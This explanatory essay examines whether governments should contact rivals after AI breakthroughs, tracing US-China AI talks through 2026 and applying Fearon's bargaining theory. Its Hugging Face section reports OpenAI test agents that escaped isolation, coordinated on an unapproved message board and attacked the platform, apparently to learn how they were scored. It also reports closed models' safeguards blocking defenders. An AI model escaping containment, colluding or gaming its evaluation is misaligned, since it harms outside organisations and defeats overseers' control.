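# Should a government "pick up the phone" to a rival over an AI breakthrough?

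## What does "picking up the phone" mean, and when does the question arise?

In the spring of 2026 a leak revealed that Anthropic, an American AI company, was holding back a new model named Mythos. According to the newsletter *AI #162*, Anthropic believed that the model offered "a step change in cyber capabilities", meaning it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Only Anthropic's researchers, a few partners and some vetted security specialists could use it, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published that May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Chinese companies might be six to twelve months behind. Officials in Beijing faced a system well beyond any that their own companies had, and they had no open way to test it.

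In arguments over AI policy, "picking up the phone" means contacting a rival government directly to talk about a new AI system, whether by phone, by letter, or in a meeting of officials. The question arises after a breakthrough, which is a sudden gain in AI capability that one country's developers have and the rival's do not. The country that is ahead is called the leader here, and the country that is behind is called the follower. The follower can race harder, restrict exports, threaten, or wait, and it can also contact the leader. The leader can keep quiet about what its companies have built, or it can call before the follower does. In 2026 the leader was the United States and the follower was China, but the same reasoning would apply if their places were reversed, or to two other rivals.

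### A slogan and how people hear it

The phrase was in use by November 2024, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz used it in the headings of two sections of his weekly newsletter, *AI #91*, without explaining it. He wrote "Pick Up the Phone everyone" after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics tests, about nine weeks after o1-preview came out. He used the phrase again about a US commission on China, which had advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Mowshowitz likened this to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He used the phrase a third time, approvingly, when the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear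 weapons. He granted that the agreement was symbolic, but took it as evidence that the two governments could reach one.

Many people hear a proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a mock dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, begins with a supporter who wants America to negotiate a mutual pause in AI development with China. The opponent answers, "We can't unilaterally pause AI! China would destroy us!" The supporter asks in turn whether the real objection is that China would refuse, that it would sign and then cheat, or that a pause would cost too much. Each time, the opponent returns to the dangers of stopping alone, which nobody in the conversation has proposed.

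The opponent is a caricature, and Alexander's sympathies are plain, but something close to the exchange has taken place in public. On September 8, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quoted the remark in its proposal for talks. Bessent's reason may be correct, but he treated China's answer as known, and a call is one way to find it out. Asking a rival whether it would stop doesn't commit anyone to stopping, and companies can keep training models while the diplomats talk.

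### Four things a call can be

A call to a rival can be a warning, a question, a reassurance or an offer to bargain. An offer to bargain is the most ambitious of these, and part of the trouble is that people assume every call is one.

In a warning, one government tells the other about a danger it may not have noticed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from their testing environment, as the host Sebastian Mallaby recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. If those models had headed for computers in China, Washington would have had reason to warn Beijing within the hour. A standing line for such warnings is called an incident channel. Warnings can also cover more ordinary matters. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, a podcast interview from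 July 2026, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, proposed that each country tell the other about security holes it finds in the other's banks and power grids.

Graylin also wanted hotlines so that neither government would mistake a terrorist attack for an attack by the other state. In that case, the caller would ask whether the other government was responsible. A follower that has just heard of a breakthrough also has questions, such as what the system can do and whether the leader's armed forces have it.

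A government may call to reassure a rival that has not asked for reassurance. The leader might say that it will not turn a hacking model on the follower's power stations, or the follower might deny that it is running a secret crash programme. Such statements are easy to make, so the listener has reason to discount them. Still, neither government can address a fear it does not know about. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review argued for more discussions between Chinese and Western groups to establish "what each side is fearing and watching".

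An offer to bargain requires the most from both sides, because each must give something up. The Center for American Progress wanted Washington to open talks on the pace of automated AI development, and an agreement to slow down gets most of the attention. Smaller offers include the mutual limits on using advanced models against civilian infrastructure that Geopolitechs mentioned, and an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, which was the first of the center's five proposed goals.

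### Three kinds of breakthrough

Whether any of these calls makes sense depends on what has happened. The simplest case is a public release. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a model named Kimi K3, and eleven days later it posted the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A release like this can shake a rival's confidence, but the rival's experts can use the product the same day and find out for themselves most of what they would ask over the phone. A call would mostly be about what third parties might do with the model.

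A specific dangerous skill, such as the one Mythos showed, is a different matter. The model seemed able to produce working chains of exploits quickly, which would automate part of an attack as well as the search for weak points. Most of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, according to Geopolitechs, and Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to operators of critical infrastructure asking their boards to reassess the danger. The follower has reason to worry about the leader as long as those flaws stay open. The leader has reason to worry too, because, according to Geopolitechs, if the United States locks such models away and China does not, terrorists and criminals can get the same capability from the Chinese side once Chinese companies catch up.

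AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than either, because it might turn a lead of some months into one that keeps growing. A company whose models do much of its research would improve them faster, use the improved models for more research, and perhaps reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field). Graylin called this a false narrative, arguing that new knowledge takes experiments, data and access to the physical world, which even a very intelligent machine has to wait for. But Jewish World Review reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called for "voluntary slowdowns" until there were shared safety standards, and that Anthropic had said in June that slowing down "would likely be a good thing". If the companies are right to worry, this is the breakthrough most worth a call and also the easiest to miss, since the important system may never leave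 the company's own computers. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", though since that month Washington has used "super intelligence" to mean AI of every sort.

### How a government finds out, and why it may be wrong

Even a public release is easy to misread in the first days. On July 20, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported analysts' view that K3 could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) noted Moonshot's claim that its model was comparable to the best American ones on the market. A week after the release, two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center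 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported their own tests. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. They tested only hacking, so Moonshot's broader claim could still have been true. But an official who had called Beijing on July 20 about a Chinese model that matched America's best at hacking would have been calling about a capability K3 did not have.

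A rival government cannot test an unreleased model. It has only leaks and the company's own statements, which serve commercial and other purposes. Espionage can add to these, and companies do not always guard their secrets well. In the week that news of Mythos got out, for example, the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also leaked. But a spy who obtains an internal memo learns only what the company believes about its model, which may be wrong. A government that calls about stolen information also risks revealing how it got it.

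Leading companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so either government will tend to underestimate its rival if it judges by released products. When DeepSeek released its competitor to o1-preview, the policy analyst Dean Ball asked whether people in China could already use it. If so, he reasoned, China's approval rules meant that DeepSeek had finished the model at least a month earlier, and the real gap was shorter than nine weeks.

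Overestimates happen too. One member of the US commission told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the commission's 793-page 2024 report and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that America race and none offering evidence that China was racing. Beijing might not have answered a question honestly, but asking would at least have shown that Washington did not know whether China was racing.

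### The company in between

Companies develop the leading models in both the US and China, so the officials on a call will not have built the system they are discussing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) called these companies "the world's foremost experts on the products they are building". It advised the US government to work closely with them on any talks with China, partly so that officials would not accidentally give away trade secrets or security information. It also warned that the companies have their own interests.

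The Chinese government may be no better informed. By Graylin's account, it neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek, then a lab of about a hundred people, until the company's models drew worldwide attention around January 2025. Officials scolded the founder for giving away such a good model, then relented when they saw how well other countries received it. In 2026 a food delivery company surprised the industry with a model that Graylin put a few months behind the best American models. Chinese regulators have checked more than 700 models before release so far, but they see only finished products in these checks and may not know what a company is training now or how dangerous it is. According to Jewish World Review, only five of China's ten leading developers had recently published safety test results with any release.

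A government that knows about a model may still be unable to control it. The US government had more control than its voluntary rules suggested. Graylin said that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline over possible cybersecurity threats, and that OpenAI then had to get government approval for each customer of a new model. An American official could therefore promise a rival that a certain product would stay off the market, with some chance of keeping that promise. Promising that a company will not train or privately use a model is harder, because officials would first have to know about it. And once a company has posted a model's weights, as Moonshot did, no government can recall them.

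### How far apart the United States and China are

Most estimates of the gap are in months. The usual method is to take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and count back to when an American model first reached that score. But companies release models at intervals, as the pseudonymous scaling01 explained in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so the Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. Counting from the weaker American model gives a longer gap than counting from the stronger one. On UK AISI's hacking tests, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, DeepSeek's V4 Pro landed between an American model from August 2025 and another from November, so the choice changes the estimate by about three months. scaling01 preferred to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

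The estimates also differ in what they compare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and uses it to compare the two countries. It has separately used the index to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. CAISI (2026) tested one Chinese model with its own set of tests. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The newest estimate comes from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

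| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, combined index | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best public American models | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI, in Clark | Leading open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
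| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight and leading American models | 4 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Outlook for Chinese models | up to 9 months |

The comparisons with open-weight models are relevant to China because Chinese companies make the best ones. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, to be probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the American frontier. Together, the 2026 figures suggest a gap of four to nine months. Chinese companies may be heading toward the higher number, under pressure from export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

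Some sources give the gap as a percentage rather than in months, which makes it sound much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. This can be consistent with a gap of several months, because models may score about the same on everyday tasks and still differ on harder ones. Figures that Geopolitechs collected in May put the best American and Chinese models 0.4 percentage points apart on a common programming test, but in blind comparisons by users, the American lead was much wider on expert-level tasks than overall. UK AISI likewise found a somewhat longer gap on drawn-out attacks against simulated networks than on narrow hacking tasks. The hard tasks matter most to a government deciding whether to call.

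These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test, so they leave out anything that companies in either country are keeping private. Even so, a lead of four to nine months is short by the standards of diplomacy. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two years later they had not held a second round.

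## What did Washington and Beijing do after the AI surprises of 2025 and 2026?

The Geneva talks of May 2024 disappointed both governments, mostly because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI in detail. Singer (2026) explained in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Washington refused to trade chips for promises about safety.

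According to Geopolitechs, some on the American side also complained in private that Beijing had sent mainly diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously engage with the dangers of the most advanced models. The American side had also raised China's own misuse of AI. A few months later, the United States held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. The two presidents still agreed that November that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

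### A Chinese surprise in January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before it answers. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and anyone could download it. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many expensive chips. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, which he said had to be "laser-focused on competing to win".

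His administration mostly did what he said. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In April, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, the best AI chip Nvidia could still sell to China, though it agreed that summer to let sales resume. In July, the White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*. R1 was not the only reason for these actions, since the two countries were also fighting over tariffs.

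The new administration showed little interest in reviving the Geneva dialogue, although some people had expected it to, and for most of the following year official negotiations about AI dealt with chips and access to computing power, according to Geopolitechs. Unofficial talks continued between experts or former officials who did not speak for their governments. The American participants wanted to discuss models that might deceive people or escape control, while the Chinese participants were more concerned with existing issues such as chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some of the Americans suggested that the two countries could compare ways of testing models without sharing the models themselves, an idea that officials took up in 2026.

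Washington's silence after R1 is weak evidence of how it would handle a more dangerous system. R1 was released publicly, so officials had few questions that only Beijing could answer. The release was worrying because it showed that the American lead was smaller than many people had thought, and a phone call would not have increased that lead.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The next surprise came in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking model whose existence had leaked earlier that spring, but did not release it to the general public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and urged the financial industry to prepare. According to Singer, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably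 soon be able to do the same.

Washington moved first, at least in public. On April 24, a Treasury official told reporters that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would discuss AI safety and the threat from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminal hackers, when they met in Beijing. In early May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering regular talks, with Bessent leading the American side. The talks might cover models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by groups using powerful open-source tools. When a reporter asked on May 7 who would lead for Beijing, China's foreign ministry replied that there was "no information available at this time".

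Trump's Beijing summit came at an awkward moment. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing the mayor of a California city of acting as an illegal agent of China.

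Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15 seems to have settled little about AI. Ten days later, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai published a piece crediting the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure how useful the newly announced channels for consultation on science and technology would be. The governments also emphasized different results for the relationship as a whole. Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine of "strategic stability", according to Liu (2026) in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Both governments used that phrase, but in Liu's reading they understood it differently.

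More than two months after the summit, the AI dialogue was still only a plan. Reuters reported on July 21 that the governments intended to hold one, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it was afraid of falling behind. Days earlier, China had signed up 28 countries as AI partners at a conference in Shanghai, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

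### The break-in at Hugging Face

That same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

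Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the UN Security Council how his staff had defended against the attack. They first tried closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, presumably because defending against an attack can look much like carrying one out. They then fought off the attack with an open-source Chinese model. Delangue offered this account, reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), as an argument for open models.

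AI was already on the agenda in Beijing two months before the break-in, but the incident may help explain the form of the September talks, when the Americans proposed a line for reporting incidents. Until the break-in, an AI system attacking an outside organisation without being told to had been mostly a hypothetical example in proposals for such lines. The case was also fairly easy for diplomats, because both the agents and the damaged platform belonged to American companies. Had the agents broken into a Chinese company, Beijing would have had to decide whether it was looking at an accident or an American attack.

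### September in New York and Washington

Xi was due in Washington on September 23, and expectations were low. On September 9, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, said it expected a "maintenance check" on the promises made in Beijing, with few new topics. Bessent had dismissed an AI pause the day before. Less than two weeks later, he was negotiating about AI with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York.

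The meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's commerce ministry announced afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents relevant to national security, but he did not yet have the president's approval. On September 21, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* that Trump had not yet decided.

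Trump's public remarks that week gave little sign that he would say yes. He told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared rules. Altman wanted countries to report incidents to each other quickly. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The next steps would be ways to check compliance and then a global alert system. On September 24, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was also China's position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the US Department of Justice. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to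 keep AI "always under human control".

Late on September 25, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create an incident channel. Trump had accepted the channel while still refusing guardrails. These positions are compatible because a promise to report accidents doesn't commit a government to slower development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts saw value in the new working groups, which might stop disputes from escalating.

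Beijing published its own list of eight results the next day. AI was seventh, between a crackdown on drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the American and Chinese passages on AI together, and their wording was close. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting, whereas Beijing wrote "in November 2026".

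The governments also disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese list, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) carried in full, does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The two texts should still cover the same systems, since Washington's term includes all AI. A more serious problem is that neither text defines "incident". Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

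After listing the eight results, Beijing added that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If they do, the countries will have two communication lines, and an AI system's attack on a military network could fall under either line.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*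 (2026) also quoted his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries.

Before the Beijing summit, Singer had recommended comparing test methods, and the Americans in the unofficial dialogue had suggested something similar. He thought China had become a better partner for this since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer also wanted to limit what each side disclosed. In his view, the governments could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts they use to draw out sensitive information.

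Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The mood was warm, although the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not describe them. According to the same article, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not what the word meant. He may have been talking about AI in general.

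The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quoted three versions of it from the same interview. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The third version would allow a general to order an operation and leave an AI system to choose the targets, which the first would prohibit.

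The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), did not mention guardrails, weapons, the dialogue or the incident channel. In its one sentence on AI, Xi said that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua did not present this as something the two governments had agreed. Beijing may well accept the military pledge, since it is consistent with what Xi said and with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But an American official who wanted to hold China to it could cite only Bessent's word. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by late November how the pledge would work.

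| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange (September) | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents", undefined | For "AI incidents", undefined |
| Name of the technology (September) | Leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No agreement listed |
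| Human control (November) | An agreement on military decisions, in three versions | Xi's general call for human control of AI |

### Did the November exchange take place?

Whether the governments kept their promise depends on what counts as an exchange. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which drew on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, took the exchange in the September text to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent's statement that the meeting would advance the dialogue fits that reading. If it is right, the governments kept their promise, but the two presidents had only an hour to discuss everything, including tariffs, Iran and Taiwan, which was hardly enough time to compare methods for testing models.

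There has been no clear public confirmation of a separate session between officials or technical experts, though one could have taken place quietly. By comparison, the new Board of Trade, which the leaders had also promised, held its first meeting by video on November 13, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

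The status of the incident channel is just as uncertain. The two governments agreed in September to establish it, and on November 10 Bessent was still describing it only as agreed. Neither the September texts nor the reports of his speech specified who would staff it or when it would open. Until there is some sign of a test message or a named office at each end, the safest assumption is that the governments have not yet set it up.

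Since Shenzhen, most of the news has been about competition. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip limits, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the improvement in relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

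### Did Mythos cause the talks?

In May 2026, Geopolitechs cautiously argued that Mythos was one very important reason AI safety had returned to the agenda. The post compared the model to the Chernobyl disaster, after which governments created an international system for reporting nuclear accidents. The timing fits, since official dialogue on AI safety had been frozen for nearly two years and thawed within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The subject also fits. The Treasury official who announced the agenda spoke of non-state actors, and Mythos had made people fear criminals with a powerful hacking model. Bessent, who had warned the banks, went on to lead the talks.

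All of this is circumstantial, and there are other explanations. One is that the two leaders already had meetings planned. Trump had accepted Xi's invitation to Beijing in November 2025, months before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos, and the two men had also planned a return visit to Washington. Summits in Shenzhen and Miami were scheduled too. With up to four meetings in one year, officials needed things for their leaders to agree on, and a promise to talk about AI is easy to make. The trade truce may have mattered as much. The September dialogue took place inside the trade consultations, between the men who were negotiating tariffs, and both governments wanted those negotiations to go well. China also wanted looser chip controls, and may have hoped that talks on AI would help it get them.

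These explanations account well for the place and the people, but they don't easily explain why the dialogue on AI safety didn't restart in 2025. That year, American and Chinese officials also held several rounds of trade talks, Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October, and R1 had been a large AI surprise. Mythos is the most obvious candidate for what changed between October 2025 and April 2026. It isn't the only one, because GPT-5.5 had shown similar skills and Chinese researchers were taking extreme risks more seriously than before.

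The Chinese commentators' explanation, that Washington was afraid of losing its lead, doesn't fit the dates. The Treasury put AI on the agenda in April, but the events the commentators cited happened in July. Geopolitechs also describes a broader theory, held by some Chinese observers, that the United States seeks negotiations when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. But R1 was strong evidence that the lead was small, and Washington responded with pressure.

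Even without Mythos, Trump and Xi would probably have met in Beijing, and Bessent and He would probably have met in New York to talk about tariffs. They might also have made polite remarks about AI. But without Mythos, it is much harder to explain why the Treasury raised AI attacks by terrorists that April, or why the Americans proposed an incident channel. An account from the officials who drew up the April agenda could still show that this interpretation is wrong.

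The United States, which was ahead in AI, sought the talks after an advance by one of its own companies, even though China had more to fear from a model it could not inspect. Washington had its own reasons to talk. If it made American companies hold back dangerous models for review, Chinese companies would catch up faster unless Beijing did something similar. Once they caught up, American banks would be vulnerable to anyone who got hold of the Chinese models.

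## What can talking change between rivals, in theory?

Talks between Washington and Beijing can reduce the danger only if they change what one of the governments does next. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked a related question about why governments fail to settle their disputes before going to war. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on roughly those terms without fighting.

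Fearon used the example of two players who must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that leaves each of them more than $30. He called these splits the bargaining range. In general, if one side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost it c₁ and its rival c₂ as fractions of the stake, that side's share can lie anywhere between p − c₁ and p + c₂. Because fighting is costly, the range exists even when one side is much stronger. A player with an 80 percent chance of winning would insist on more than $60, but the weaker player would expect to gain nothing from a fight and so would still prefer a small share.

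Even if only one government can be first in AI, rivals can still trade access to models or chips, or agree to limits on military use. Fearon thought side payments could in principle make almost any dispute divisible. Rivals could also agree to slow down together, which could reduce the risk they both run if they cut corners on safety to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

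Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments miss deals that both would prefer. The first is private information, which means one side knows something about its own strength or intentions that the other doesn't. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and can't credibly promise not to. Talking can help with private information if the listener believes what it hears, but it can't solve a commitment problem by itself.

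### Why asking is often not enough

Suppose that each of Fearon's players is certain of winning. Each now values the fight at $80, so no split of $100 will satisfy them both. They can't both be right, and if they pooled what they knew, they would reach a shared estimate and find a deal. But each player gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is.

In Fearon's model, one government announces which interests it would fight for before its rival decides how much to take. If the rival took less whenever the announcement sounded tough, the government would sound tough whether or not it meant to fight. The rival knows this, so it ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken. Game theorists call statements like this, which require no sacrifice and bind nobody, "cheap talk."

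On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German state secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The two governments were in contact throughout the crisis, and a better means of communication would not have made the warning more believable.

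An American official who told Beijing that a new model was weaker than rumoured would have the same difficulty, because he might say so even if the model were stronger. To be believed, a government can send a costly signal, which is an action that a bluffing government would be unwilling to take. Fearon listed five common ones: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making statements that would be politically embarrassing to retract at home. These mostly show a willingness to fight, and some make war more likely. A country that wants to calm its rival needs signals that a country with aggressive plans would be unwilling to send.

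A leader with a powerful hacking model could, for example, give the follower a list of the flaws the model had found in the follower's power grid. Once the follower repaired them, the leader could no longer use them in an attack. A leader planning such an attack would be reluctant to hand over the complete list, so receiving a list would give the follower some reassurance. But the follower couldn't be sure that the leader hadn't kept the most useful flaws to itself.

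It is hard for a government to prove its strength to a rival by talking. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. According to Fearon, they could not convey this by telling the Russians, who had no reason to believe them. They could have explained how they planned to win, but that would have reduced their chances of winning. A government that demonstrated a cyberweapon to its rival would face the same trade-off.

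Talk works better when neither side gains by lying. Fearon mentioned a case where each government would attack only if it expected the other to, and thought that communication should easily resolve it. A warning about an AI agent that has escaped onto the internet is fairly close to this case, since both governments want to stop the agent. The warning might still be a cover story for a deliberate attack, but the caller usually has little reason to make it up. Repeated dealings also help, because a government that expects to call again has a reputation to protect.

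### A worked example

Suppose the leader and the follower are competing over something worth 1 now and 9 later, such as influence over how the world uses AI. In a conflict, which could be anything from sabotaging data centres to open war, each side loses 1 and the winner takes everything from then on. The follower has a 50 percent chance of winning today, but believes the leader's breakthrough will soon cut this to 20 percent.

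If the follower acts against the leader's programme now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the leader can concede at most the 1 at stake today. Later, the leader will only need to offer what the follower could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8, so the follower acts.

Now suppose that the breakthrough is less impressive than the follower thinks, and that its true chance later will be 45 percent. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + (0.45 × 9 − 1) = 4.05, slightly more than 4, so waiting can be the better choice. The break-even point is a later chance of 4/9, or about 44 percent. A follower that wrongly believes its chance will be 20 percent would start an unnecessary conflict, which information it trusted could prevent. Tests by an outside body might be enough, such as the British and American tests that showed the early claims about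 Kimi K3 were overstated.

If the true figure is 20 percent, accurate information only confirms the follower's fears. Both sides would still prefer an even split, which gives them 5 each, to a conflict now, which is worth 4 to each. But the follower can receive at most 1 now, so it needs at least 3 of the 9 that comes later to do as well as it would in a conflict. The leader could sincerely promise this on the phone. When the time came, though, it could offer only 0.8 and keep 8.2 rather than 6, and the follower would have to accept. Both sides can see this in advance, so the follower starts a conflict while it still has an even chance of winning.

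As Fearon pointed out, the lack of trust comes from the situation rather than a misunderstanding, and it would remain even if each government knew the other's motives perfectly. The follower fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once the leader is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

The calculation follows Fearon in assuming that the leader will dictate the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead asked how much a country gaining strength could credibly promise. It can't credibly promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. In the example, the leader could later get 0.8 × 9 − 1 = 6.2 by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise the follower is 2.8. Waiting is then worth up to 3.8, which is still less than 4, and the break-even point falls to 2/9, or about 22 percent.

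| Follower's later chance of prevailing | Acting now | Waiting, if the leader dictates later terms | Waiting, if the leader keeps the most generous promise it can believably make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
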